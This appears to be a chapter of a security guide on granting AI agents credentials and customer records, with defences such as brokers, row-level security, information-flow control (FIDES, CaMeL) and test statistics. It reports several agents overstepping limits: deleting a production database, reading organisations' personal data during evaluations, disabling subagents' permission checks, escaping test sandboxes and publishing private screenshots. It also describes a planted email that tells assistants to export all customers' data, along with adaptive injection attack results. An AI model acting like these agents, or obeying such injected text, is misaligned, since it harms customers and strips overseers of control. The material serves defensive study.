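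The scope can come from the key or from the broker's rules. A restricted key is more reliable because the service enforces it even if the broker has a fault. Broker rules are useful when the service offers only broad keys, but they can be hard to write. Many services use separate addresses for listing refunds and issuing them, so the broker can permit one and block the other. Some services receive every operation at a single address, with the command in the body of the request, so a broker that checks only the address would treat reading and deleting the same way.

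The responses a broker passes back to an agent can also contain credentials. Hosting services often let a customer list an application's settings, which may include the database password. An agent with a read-only hosting credential could request those settings through the broker and receive the password, which no broker controls. Before granting read-only access, the shop should therefore check whether any of the readable data is itself a secret.

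Human approval can catch some misuse. Codex always asks for approval before a connected tool performs an action that the tool labels as destructive. OpenAI also offers an automatic reviewer, a second agent that looks for attempts to search for credentials, send data out or destroy things. But it checks only actions that require approval. If the shop has configured the broker as a permitted destination, the reviewer may never check the 500 refunds. A limit in the broker, such as five refunds per session, would stop the sixth request however the tool labels it.

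### The PocketOS deletion, step by step

In April 2026, an agent doing a routine task in staging at PocketOS found a long-lived token for the whole Railway account and used it to delete the production database. The incident shows how these properties work together, because at each step a missing control could have prevented the deletion or limited the damage.

The OECD's incident monitor lists significant data loss, but Railway says PocketOS has all its data back. Both can be true if the monitor's entry describes the period before the recovery.

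| Step | Missing control |
|---|---|
| Somebody creates a token for the whole account | Scope limited to one project and the operations it needs |
| The token works in production as well as staging | Environment binding |
| The token remains valid on the user's machine | A short lifetime, or a broker that holds the token |
| The agent finds the token during other work | A sandbox that contains only the project's files |
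| The agent sends the deletion command | A network rule or broker that blocks deletions, or approval by a person |
| Railway deletes the database at once | A delay during which the owner can undo the deletion |
| The backups appear to be gone | A backup that the same token cannot reach, and a rehearsed recovery |

Environment binding alone would have prevented this deletion. The sandbox alone would have too, because the agent would never have found the token. A short token lifetime would have helped only if the token had expired before the agent found it. A broker for the agent's own credentials would not have helped while another token remained in a readable file.

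Before a company relies on a broker, it should search for keys that the agent can already read, then revoke them or move them into the vault. Otherwise, the agent could bypass the broker by using old keys left on developers' laptops.

### Credentials that nobody granted

Agents can also use credentials that belong to other organisations. CERT-In, India's national agency for computer security incidents, published a warning about this on 15 October 2026, with a severity rating of "critical". According to CERT-In's *Advisories*, several AI model providers had told the agency that their models reached the live systems of Indian organisations during research and evaluation on the internet. The models went beyond their assigned tasks and read business records, including personal data and confidential material.

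The models got in with credentials and connection settings that the organisations had left exposed in application configuration and public code repositories. Some cloud roles also had overly broad permissions. A cloud role is a set of permissions that a cloud service gives to a program without a password, so any code that runs under the role can use them. The models also found and used the same exposed credential in separate operations.

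None of the organisations noticed the agents' access. They learned of it because the providers reviewed their own tests and reported it. Bot Mutiny's *CERT-In Says AI Agents Read Personal Data at Indian Organizations During Testing* (2026) cites TechCrunch's report that CERT-In did not name the providers or the organisations, or reveal whether the agents had changed anything. TechCrunch also noted that CERT-In did not describe any use of software flaws. The agents seem to have used access that had been left available.

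The incident has two practical consequences for a company with its own agents. First, exposed keys are now easier to find because agents search quickly and thoroughly, so the company cannot rely on a key in a forgotten file going unnoticed. Second, a log is of little use unless somebody looks at it or sets an alert. A broker makes a useful alert possible because, if every legitimate use of a key comes from the broker's address, a request from any other address means that somebody has a copy of the key.

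CERT-In also described a separate campaign by criminals who used AI tools, in which victims who had fixed only part of the problem suffered new and larger attacks within days. After a leak, a company should therefore replace every credential the agent could have read, including those that show no sign of use. OpenAI advises revoking a credential as soon as exposure is suspected. Doing this quickly requires a list of which systems depend on which key, which is much easier to make before a leak.

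### What must come before each kind of credential

A read-only credential cannot delete anything, so its main risk is disclosure. Before the agent starts, the key should be behind a broker or removed, and its scope should exclude unneeded records and other secrets. Row-level permissions can further limit access to customer records. The network controls around the sandbox must also be working by then, because the agent still receives the data when a broker hides the key.

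A credential with write access adds the risk of wrong or malicious changes. The company needs a list of permitted operations, limits on their number and size, and a tested way to undo them. Writing to staging needs less preparation than writing to production, as long as the staging credential doesn't work in production. A developer can check this in a minute by using it to try a harmless production request.

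An agent with an administrative credential can change permissions, create further credentials or delete entire systems. It can therefore remove the controls that make the other two kinds of credential acceptable, for instance by giving itself a broader token or turning off logging.

| Control | Before a read-only credential | Before a write credential | Before an administrative credential |
|---|---|---|---|
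| Location of the key | In a broker, or removed before the agent starts | In a broker | In a broker that the credential itself cannot reconfigure |
| Scope | The records the task needs, and no secrets | Named operations, with limits on number and amount | One exact action |
| Lifetime | The session | The task | A few minutes, for a single use |
| Environment | Staging, unless the task needs live data | Staging first, with a different credential for production | A separate credential for each environment |
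| Approval | Once, when the company grants access | For actions above the limits | For every action |
| Recovery | A tested way to revoke the key | Also a tested restore and a log of changes | Also delayed deletion, and backups under another account |

Most companies have little reason to go as far as the last column. An agent can prepare an administrative change without any credential by writing the configuration or commands and explaining their effect. A person then reads them and runs them from an account that the agent cannot use. Grigorev adopted a similar rule after the accident at DataTalks.Club, when he stopped letting his agent run Terraform commands. This adds a few minutes to each change, but administrative changes are usually rare enough that the extra time matters little.

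## Live customer records

A support agent needs unmasked data because it writes to real people about their orders. It also needs a network connection to send replies, and it reads text from anyone who fills in a contact form. These are the three parts of the lethal trifecta. A company can remove one of them from many other agents, but it can only limit each of them in a support agent, so live customer records are the hardest data to grant access to safely.

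Suppose Anna Joensen, the online shop's only customer in the Faroe Islands, opens a support ticket because her cello strings never arrived. She pastes in an email that she believes came from the courier, but an attacker wrote it. Below a long legal notice, in a part Anna has not read, the email contains an instruction for automated assistants to collect the names, addresses and recent orders of all customers and send them to a "delivery audit" address.

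### Only the customer's own rows

It is safer for the shop's agent to act with the permissions of the person it serves, and for the database to enforce them. If the shop instead gives the agent a database account that can read every customer's record, and tells it in the prompt to look up only the person who wrote, the limit depends on the model following the prompt. Lahjouji and Colaco cite benchmarks in which even strong models handled conflicting permissions poorly.

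Many databases can do this with row-level security, a rule that the database applies to every query on a table. When Anna signs in, the shop's server opens a session for customer 48213. The rule on the orders table lets the session read only rows with that customer number. If the agent obeys the pasted email and requests all orders, the database returns only Anna's six.

This works only if the agent cannot choose the number. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, developers often keep the number in a session setting, and a program that can run any SQL command can usually change that setting. The server should set the number itself and give the agent a few fixed functions instead of letting it write its own SQL. The number also has to come from a login. Anyone can sign an email "Anna Joensen", so when a ticket arrives by email, the shop can send a sign-in link to the address on her account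 before the agent opens her records.

An agent that helps staff needs a further limit, because it may inherit a support clerk's permission to read the records of all 100,000 customers. When the clerk opens a ticket, the shop can limit the agent's session to the customer who wrote it. The log should show the agent, the clerk and the ticket for each record read.

In 2025, security researchers showed that an agent that bypasses these rules can leak private data. They attacked a test project on Supabase, a database hosting service, by posting a support ticket that contained instructions for an agent. A developer's coding agent later read the ticket while going through recent messages. The agent's key was exempt from the row-level rules, so it could read a private table, and it copied the contents into the ticket's thread, where the attacker could read them just by opening the ticket.

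The row-level rules would have stopped a customer from reading that table, but they did not apply to the agent's more powerful key. The data left in a reply to a ticket, which is a normal destination for any support agent's output, so a network allowlist would not have blocked it.

### Only the fields the task needs

With row-level security, the agent can still read everything the shop stores about Anna. To answer a question about a late parcel, it needs the order number, dispatch date, courier's status and perhaps the town, but not her birth date, payment details or other orders. The shop can give the agent a function that returns only the four fields it needs.

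Staff who analyse many kinds of data need a more general method. Lahjouji and Colaco describe systems that generate masked views automatically and tie each one to a declared purpose. A view looks like a table but shows only chosen columns. The shop's "delivery enquiry" view might omit the payment columns that its "refund" view includes.

Sometimes the agent needs only the result of a comparison. To confirm an address, the function can compare what the customer typed with the stored address and return "match" or "no match". An impostor then cannot get the agent to reveal the address, but the shop must also limit the number of guesses.

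*LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more flexible design called AgentSandbox. A permanent agent keeps the user's profile and creates a temporary agent for each task. Between them, a "data minimiser" passes on only the data the task requires, and it can prompt the user for a reason if a release looks unjustified. The minimiser adjusts its policies based on how earlier tasks turned out, so people don't have to write a rule for every situation, but its decisions are harder to predict. The design therefore includes a separate firewall with fixed rules.

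For common tickets, the shop is better off with a fixed list of fields, which somebody can check in a few minutes. But the temporary agents are worth copying, because if the shop starts a new agent for each ticket and carries no memory over, the instruction in Anna's pasted email cannot affect the next customer.

An agent that can read only some fields of a customer record may miss the one it needs to resolve a ticket. Suppose the courier marks a parcel as delivered, but the customer, Anna, says it never came. The explanation is in her delivery note, which asks the courier to leave parcels at the school where she teaches. The shop can release the note to the agent only when a customer disputes a delivery, so most tickets about late parcels never expose a delivery note.

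### A quota on records

Row and field rules can contain mistakes, and some staff agents need to read many customers in a day. A quota limits the damage in both cases. The number of records that a faulty or hijacked agent can expose is at most

records per minute × minutes until somebody stops it

If an agent is limited to 10 customer records a minute and detection takes 30 minutes, it can expose 300 records. Without that limit, a single query at a company with a million customers could expose every record before the alert.

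The quota only slows an agent down, so somebody still has to notice misuse and stop it. At 10 records a minute, an agent would need about 69 days to read a million records. If nobody notices for a day, it can read 14,400.

A limit on records per ticket can also speed up detection. If a normal ticket needs one or two records, the shop can allow five, then block the session and alert a person on the sixth request. An attacker can open 200 tickets and collect five records from each, so the shop also needs a limit across all sessions.

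The shop has to count the records a query reads, not the rows it returns, because SQL can join a million email addresses into one long value and return it as a single row. A query can also reveal something about a person without returning that person's record. "How many customers in the Faroe Islands have an overdue payment?" returns only a number, but if Anna is the shop's only customer there, the answer "1" reveals that she owes money. Giving the agent fixed functions avoids both problems more reliably than trying to recognise every such query.

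### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control adds to the read limits above by restricting where data can go after the agent has read it. Each piece of data carries a label, and the software combines the labels when the agent combines the data. Before any data leaves the system, a check outside the model compares its label with the destination.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use labels with two parts. The confidentiality part can list who may read the data. The integrity part records whether the data comes from a trusted source. On Anna's ticket, the labels might develop like this:

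| Step | Who may read the data | Trusted? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent reads the order's status | Anna, support staff, warehouse | Yes |
| 2. The agent reads the ticket with the pasted email | Anna, support staff | No |
| 3. The agent writes a summary from both | Anna, support staff | No |

The summary's readers are the people who may read both sources:

{Anna, support, warehouse} ∩ {Anna, support} = {Anna, support}

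The summary counts as untrusted because one of its sources is untrusted. The agent may send it to Anna but not to the warehouse, even though the warehouse could have received the order status alone. It also may not send it to the "delivery audit" address, which is on neither list.

Under a second rule, the agent may take actions with consequences, such as issuing a refund, only if both the decision and its details are based on trusted data. Costa and colleagues point out that the rule about readers does not by itself stop an agent from following an injected instruction, but it does limit where the data can go if the agent follows one.

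Labels are awkward to use with language models because a model can draw on anything in its prompt. The safe assumption is that each output inherits every label in the prompt. Once the agent has read Anna's ticket, every later action counts as untrusted, so a person would have to approve even a routine refund.

### CaMeL: a plan made before the agent reads the ticket

One way around this problem is to split the work between a planning model, which can call tools but reads only trusted text, and a quarantined model, which reads the untrusted text but has no tools. Willison proposed this arrangement in 2023, and Debenedetti and colleagues published a working version, CaMeL, in 2025.

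In CaMeL, as Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, the planning model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, then writes a short Python program. For a ticket about a missing parcel, the program might do the following:

1. Fetch the ticket and store its text in a variable.
2. Have the quarantined model extract the order number from the text.
3. Look up the delivery status of that order.
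4. Have the quarantined model draft a reply from the ticket and the status.
5. Send the reply to the customer who opened the ticket.

A special interpreter runs the program, tracking where each value came from and checking the security rules before each tool call. This guarantees control-flow integrity, which means that untrusted text can affect which existing branch the program takes but cannot add a step. This program has no step that exports customer records or writes to a new address, so the pasted email cannot make it do either.

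The email could still lead the quarantined model to extract the wrong order number or write a misleading reply. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that follows its user's plan to pay an invoice but sends the money to an account number supplied by an attacker. CaMeL's rules can require that an account number come from a trusted source, but somebody has to write such rules for each tool, and the protection is only as complete as those rules. If the model extracts the wrong order number in the shop's case, row-level security still prevents the database from returning another customer's order.

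CaMeL and similar systems assume that the user's request is trustworthy. This is reasonable for a personal assistant, but a support ticket can come from anyone. The shop therefore has to write the trusted request itself, such as "handle ticket 5012 with the missing-parcel procedure", and treat everything in the ticket as data. This suits common problems, but a complaint that fits no procedure should go to a person.

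### FIDES: hiding only what is untrusted

Someone or something must still choose the procedure based on what the customer wrote. FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, hides a tool's result from the planning model only when the result would give the prompt a stricter label. To make such a choice, the planner can then have a quarantined model answer a question about the hidden text from a fixed set of answers, such as "late parcel", "refund", "address change" or "other". The software rejects any other answer, so an instruction planted in the text can cause a wrong choice but cannot pass a new command to the planner.

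The planner can also open the hidden text in full. After that, its actions count as untrusted, and the policy check blocks those that require trusted data.

FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, meaning that confidential data cannot flow directly anywhere its label forbids. The guarantee does not cover what an observer can infer from the agent's behaviour. If the shop's agent contacts a debt collector only about customers who have missed three payments, a message containing just Anna's name reveals that she has missed three payments.

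Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings. With policy checks on, none of the benchmark's attacks succeeded. The table shows the share of tasks that GPT-4o completed when not under attack.

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
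| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

On average across the four settings, the checks cut the ordinary agent's success from 84% to 42%, and FIDES recovered only 8 of those 42 lost points. Many of the failures were intended. Several banking tasks, for example, told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids. Other failures occurred because GPT-4o had trouble with the hidden variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 points to 16.

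### What the 2026 results add

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL with five models on 112 tasks in which one agent delegates work to several others. CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Better models seem to be better at planning without seeing the data. The researchers had to describe the format of every tool's output in advance, because the planner writes its program before any output exists. They ran CaMeL without rules about who may read which data, and adding such rules could further reduce the share of completed tasks.

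The same researchers found that CaMeL's protection can fail when one agent passes data to another. They built a system in which a coordinating agent uses a second agent to query a database and a third to send messages, and CaMeL protects each agent. A user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack, but the database contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The first two agents treated the instruction as data. The coordinator then included the summary, including the instruction, in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its trusted user and sent both the Slack message and the email.

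A shop that uses one agent to sort tickets and another to answer them could have this problem. A fix called multi-CaMeL sends instructions and data through separate channels and blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output. It stopped the remaining attacks in the researchers' benchmark and lowered scores on the 112 tasks by only another 3.2 points on average, or 0.85 points for the two strongest models.

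Girrens and Wang studied prompt injections that do their harm later. An agent might save details from an invoice on Monday and use them for a payment on Tuesday, without a record of where they came from. Their system, SPA, stores each result with its label and shows later planners only a description of the result. This stopped almost all delayed attacks. But turning on the information-flow checks reduced completed tasks on AgentDojo from 53.0% to 29.0%, mainly because many ordinary tasks require an agent to act on outside information. SPA also doesn't let the planner revise a rejected plan, which probably contributed to the drop. Support work would face the same difficulty, since nearly every refund begins with something a customer wrote.

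Labels can also protect against people who extract data through ordinary requests. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) obtained private information from agents without injecting any instructions. In one attack, a person shared a document and invited the agent to fill in its part. In another, the person asked the agent to clean up a list of real and invented records, and its refusal to delete some entries revealed that those were real. Instructions to protect privacy often failed because the agent did not recognise that either request sought information.

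The FlowSeal defence labels each record with its owner and runs a check outside the agent's conversation on every attempt to write or share data. It reduced leaks to almost nothing, and the agent completed nearly as many legitimate tasks as it did without the defence. One part still relies on a language model to compare the protected records with the proposed output, but that model does not receive the attacker's conversation.

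The shop can get much of this protection without a research system. When the agent works on Anna's ticket, the server can send every reply only to the address on Anna's account and give the agent no other way to send anything. This is a simple form of information-flow control with one label and one permitted destination. It fails when a ticket legitimately involves a third party, such as the courier. Those tickets need either proper labels or a person to handle them.

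### What each kind of control covers

Lahjouji and Colaco compared nine kinds of privacy control for agents in a June 2026 survey. They call access control, which includes row-level rules, the primary control because it limits exposure before a leak can happen. But only information-flow control covered both of the risks they found least protected: leaks that build up from several permitted disclosures, and inferences drawn across sessions.

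Two messages that access rules permit separately can together reveal private information about a customer. For example, on Monday a shop's agent tells a courier that the parcel for customer 48213 is for the island's cello teacher. On Tuesday it sends the same courier a list of customers, identified only by number, who must pay cash on delivery because they have missed payments. Customer 48213 is on the list, so the courier can work out that the cello teacher has missed payments.

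An information-flow system can catch this only if it still has a record on Tuesday of what the courier learned on Monday. Costa and colleagues note that a policy could take the agent's earlier actions into account, but the rules they tested check only the current action. The survey's "covers" therefore means that the method suits the problem, and current systems may still miss such leaks. Lahjouji and Colaco themselves rate information-flow control as still emerging and access control as mature. They recommend information-flow control to a builder who can adopt only one advanced mechanism, but conclude that a real deployment needs several. A sensible company would build the row, field and quota limits first, because it can use ordinary database tools.

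### Customer records in screenshots

Labels protect data only while they stay attached to it, and they can easily get lost when an agent saves a record as an image. Glow's *PixelLeak* is the original report on the 13,000 screenshots that coding agents put on GitHub. The images came from developers at more than 300 organisations.

Each case that Glow investigated began with a developer who wanted proof that a visual change worked. GitHub lets people attach images to a code review through a web browser, but not from the command line, where coding agents work. Some agents therefore put the images in a public repository, where anyone, including the reviewers, could open them. At a manufacturer with more than 100,000 employees, an agent checked a fix to an internal billing screen and published images of a utility company's billing records.

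Glow reproduced the behaviour with Claude Code on a version of Minesweeper. The agent worked out that GitHub could not display images from the private repository to reviewers, so it created a public one without considering who else could see it.

The other controls in this section would have done little. The developer may well have had permission to see the billing screen, and a handful of records would not have exceeded a quota. Scanners for leaked data read text, so they miss what is in an image. In 93% of cases, the images were in repositories under employees' own usernames, where a company's security team would be unlikely to look. At one software vendor, more than a dozen agents saved the workaround as a reusable skill within a week and uploaded over a thousand images and recordings.

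An information-flow system could have blocked the upload if the screenshot tool had copied the billing record's label to the image file, but ordinary screenshot programs and shell commands do not copy such labels. More simply, the shop's developers can test the support screen with an invented customer and give the agent a GitHub credential that cannot create public repositories. Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*, also reports Glow's advice that security teams should control the settings that let agents work unattended.

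### Disclosures that a person approves

Some legitimate requests break the usual rules. Anna might ask the shop to send her order history to her accountant, who is not on the list of permitted readers. A person should check with Anna before approving the disclosure. The shop can also require human approval when a request involves more than one customer's records, a contact address that changed in the past week, or a field that this type of ticket does not normally need.

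Approval works badly when people have to give it all day, as it did for users of Claude Code. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) call this confirmation fatigue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*. Suppose the shop receives 960 tickets a day and one clerk approves every reply in an eight-hour shift. The clerk has 30 seconds for each and will soon approve them by habit. If only 1% of the replies need approval, the clerk sees about ten a day and has time to phone the customer.

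Information-flow control can reduce the number of approvals, because the agent needs approval only when an action breaks a rule. Kolluri and colleagues measured this on AgentDojo with o3-mini. An agent that needed approval for every consequential action completed 24.3% of the tasks without help. FIDES completed 50.1%, and PRUDENTIA, the researchers' extension of FIDES, completed 59.1%. PRUDENTIA gives the planner the labels and rules so it can look for a plan that complies. With o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed about half as many approvals as FIDES but completed slightly fewer tasks, 73.2% against 75.7%.

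These results make the drawbacks of protection look smaller. The ordinary agent that completed 84% of the AgentDojo tasks had no checks at all, and few companies would let such an agent issue refunds. An agent with information-flow control gets more done alone than one that has to ask every time.

PRUDENTIA lets a person endorse a whole email as trusted, after which the agent may act on everything in it. This saves approvals, since a to-do list with ten items would otherwise need ten, but it is risky for support work. A clerk who endorsed Anna's pasted email after reading only the first paragraph would also endorse the attacker's instruction. For tickets, it is safer to approve actions one at a time. Kolluri and colleagues likewise left out any option to release private data in bulk, because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends on the situation.

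The approval screen should get its facts from the database and the labels, since an attacker can influence how the agent describes its request. For example, the agent might write "Send delivery details to the courier" when the request would send the names and addresses of 100,000 customers to an address that first appeared in the current ticket. If nobody responds, the request should expire without sending anything.

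The agent can answer Anna's own ticket without approval. It writes to the address on her account to say that the courier left the strings at the school.

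## Testing whether a safeguard is ready

Before the online shop opens any of these kinds of access, somebody has to decide whether the safeguards for it are ready. A safeguard's age is weak evidence, and so is the vendor's description of it. The shop can instead check whether each control meets four conditions, in this order:

1. The control exists.
2. It is on everywhere the agent can act.
3. It has withstood tests by people trying to get past it.
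4. If it failed, somebody would notice soon enough to limit the harm.

Checking that a control exists doesn't show that it covers everything an agent uses. A network rule, for example, does not protect a sandbox set up without it or a tool that runs outside the sandbox. Agents can also create gaps themselves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two sets of safeguards, reports that in very rare cases during use inside the company, the model started subagents (further agents that do part of the work) with their permission checks disabled. It was trying to finish the user's task. A company that checked only the main agent would have missed the gap.

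A control can also fail without anybody noticing. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes how Anthropic then reviewed its own past tests and found three previously unnoticed incidents in which Claude had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to an organisation's real systems.

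### A test for each main control

To test an egress control, a developer opens a shell in the sandbox under the agent's account and tries connections that should fail, such as to an ordinary website, the live database, and an upload page on an allowlisted site. The developer also looks up a made-up name in a domain the shop owns, because data left Salesforce through such DNS lookups. A server outside the sandbox records whatever arrives. This record is more reliable than an error message inside the sandbox, because a request can get out even if the firewall blocks the reply.

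Only the connection to the database branch should succeed. If it fails too, the whole network may be down, and the other failures don't show that the safeguard works. The developer then repeats the test through each tool that runs outside the sandbox.

To test for leaks, the shop can plant marker records for invented customers whose details appear nowhere else. One might be "Odile Brackwater", with an email address that only the shop monitors. After the agent has worked with the table for a week, a program searches the agent's answers, logs, code changes and saved files for Odile's details. Any email to her address means her record has left the company.

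A single marker catches very few leaks. If a faulty agent leaks 300 random rows from a table of 100,000, the chance that the marker is among them is only 0.3%. If markers make up 1% of the table, the chance of leaking at least one is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Adding 1,000 invented customers to a copy of the table is easy, but in the live table they would distort the sales figures unless every report excluded them. The search for leaked markers must also cover text in images.

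A support agent needs a different version of this test, because it should have access to only one customer's data at a time. The tester signs in as Odile, an invented customer, and tries to get the agent to reveal a second invented customer's address.

To test credentials, the tester gets a short-lived token, uses it once to show that it works, and tries it again after it expires. The tester then revokes a second token before it expires and retries it every minute until the service refuses it, which shows how long revocation actually takes. Each attempt should be a harmless request, such as listing one invented order, in case the control fails.

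To test a backup, someone who doesn't usually do the job should restore the latest copy into an empty environment, using only the written instructions. The tester records how long it takes before the restored shop can take an order, and how many recent orders are missing. A second exercise is to change one column in a test table, then repair it without losing changes made afterward.

These tests can also show whether anybody would notice a failure. The manager runs one without warning the staff on duty and measures how long they take to respond. If the quota is 10 records a minute and staff take two hours to respond, 1,200 records could leak.

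### What a clean record proves

The shop also wants to know how often the agent itself makes mistakes. Suppose the shop picks 300 old tickets at random, replaces the customers with invented ones and has the agent answer the tickets. No reply reveals anything to the wrong person.

Let p be the probability of a failure in one trial. If the trials are independent, the probability that all n succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which such a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

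(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

At 960 tickets a day, the shop handles 10,000 tickets in less than 11 days. Even after 300 clean trials, there could be about 100 leaks in that time. The true number may be zero, since 1% is only the highest leak rate that the trials don't rule out. Whether the shop can accept that rate depends on how much harm each leak would do.

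If one of the 300 trials fails, the bound rises to about 1.6%. If the shop fixes the cause, it has to restart the count, because the earlier trials tested a different system.

Rare behaviour is very hard to rule out by testing. Mythos 5.1 worked around safety checks, or started subagents without them, in fewer than 0.01% of the completions Anthropic monitored. A company would need about 30,000 trials without a failure to rule out a rate of 0.01%, and few will run that many. Blocking the forbidden action outside the model is usually easier than showing that the agent almost never attempts it.

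The formula also applies only to independent trials. If the firewall blocks an address once, 299 more attempts to reach the same address add almost no evidence, whereas trying 300 different routes out of the sandbox would be a useful test.

Published results need the same care. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the upper bound on the success rate would be 2.3%. Anthropic's later browser test of Fable 5.1 had 110 scenarios with ten attempts in each, and no attempt succeeded with all safeguards on. It is safer to count this as 110 trials, which gives a bound of 2.7%, than as 1,100, which gives 0.27%, because attempts within a scenario tend to succeed or fail together. Without the safeguards, 29 attempts succeeded, all in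 ten scenarios, whereas independent attempts with that success rate would have produced successes in about 26.

The bound applies only to conditions like those of the test. A bound from a sample of January's tickets may not hold for the complaints that follow a product recall. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly notes that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings.

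### Counting other companies' accidents

A company that cannot run thousands of trials can look at incidents at other organizations. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* collects 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage with no attacker involved. These cases are good evidence that ordinary use can cause harm, and they support testing for accidents as well as attacks.

A collection of reported incidents cannot give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without damage. The rate would be about one in 5,300 if the cases came from a million tasks, but about one in 5.3 million if they came from a billion. The number of accidents is also unknown, because people notice and report a deleted database but may never discover that an agent copied a customer's address into a public file. The collection could grow because agents have become more dangerous, because more people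 use them, or because more victims report what happened.

Cyera also sells data security software, including a product called Agent Guardian, so it benefits if companies worry about such accidents. That is a reason to be careful with the total, but not to dismiss the cases, many of which a reader may be able to check. The shop can use a collection like this as a list of things to test. For each case, it can ask which of its own controls would have stopped the damage, then recreate the conditions with invented data.

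### Attackers who adapt

Testing an agent on random tickets gives a fairly good estimate of how often it will fail by accident, but not of how often an attacker could make it fail. Suppose the agent fails on one unusual kind of message, which makes up 1% of normal traffic. It will fail on 1% of messages from ordinary customers, but an attacker who discovers that kind of message can send only that kind, and the agent will then fail nearly every time.

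An attacker can also use the result of each attempt to choose the next one. If the agent refuses a request for "all customer records" but answers a question about "recent delivery problems", the attacker can build on that wording. The attempts are therefore not independent, and the failure rate can rise during the attack, so the 3/n bound does not apply. According to SecurityBrief UK, Google DeepMind's research found that defences which worked well against basic attacks were less successful once the attacks adapted. A successful message also works on other targets, and Anthropic points out that a single email sent to a thousand inboxes could compromise every agent that summarises it.

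The success rate of prompt injection attacks is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes a test in which attackers succeeded against Opus 4.5, an older model, 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been about 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100. The actual increase was smaller, probably because some scenarios were much harder to attack than others. But a company doesn't know in advance whether its own product is one of the harder ones to attack.

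### Published injection rates

The most detailed recent figures come from Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1, published on 1 September 2026. The security company Gray Swan ran a benchmark with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, selected from public competitions because they worked on several models. The attacks were designed to make agents leak private data, destroy data or make payments, among other things. With 15 attempts, an attacker succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1. The rate was 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, and between 24% and 53% against most others.

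These attacks were fixed in advance. Gray Swan also has an adaptive attacker called Shade, which it trained on 40 coding scenarios using earlier Claude models. Shade then attacked newer models in the same scenarios, making 200 attempts in each. A second version of Shade trained for longer and on more varied attacks. The table gives the results with the models' reasoning mode on. "Probes" are extra software that inspects what a tool returns before the model acts on it.

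| Test | Model | Success without probes | Success with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks, 1 attempt | Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | not reported |
| Fixed attacks, 15 attempts | Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | not reported |
| Fixed attacks, 15 attempts | Opus 5 | 4.8% | not reported |
| First Shade, share of all attempts | Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 2.05% |
| First Shade, share of all attempts | Opus 5 | 2.68% | 0.39% |
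| Second Shade, share of all attempts | Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Second Shade, share of all attempts | Opus 5 | 90.93% | 18.21% |

When only the attacker changed, Opus 5 went from resisting almost all attempts to resisting fewer than one in ten. The ranking of the two models also reversed. The second Shade succeeded at least once against Fable 5.1 in 36 of the 40 scenarios, even when probes were in place.

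Anthropic calls this test highly permissive, which is fair because Shade trained on the scenarios it later attacked, while a criminal usually can't see a company's prompts or rehearse on its system. Repeated attempts also make detection more likely, but that helps the shop only if somebody is watching. Its contact form accepts messages from anyone, so an attacker could send 200 tickets over a few weeks without standing out among thousands of others.

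The figures for Fable 5.1 include requests handled by an older model, Opus 4.8, because Anthropic's safety filters can pass requests they block to that model. In the test with the second Shade and no probes, Opus 4.8 handled about 64% of the requests, and every successful attack went through it. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. Filters meant to prevent misuse of the model for hacking had therefore weakened the protection against these attacks.

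Results also depend on the kind of task. A version of Shade succeeded in 2 of 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1 when the agent controlled a computer through its graphical interface, but graphical tasks were the weakest area on the fixed benchmark. A low attack success rate on one kind of task is therefore poor evidence about another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test.

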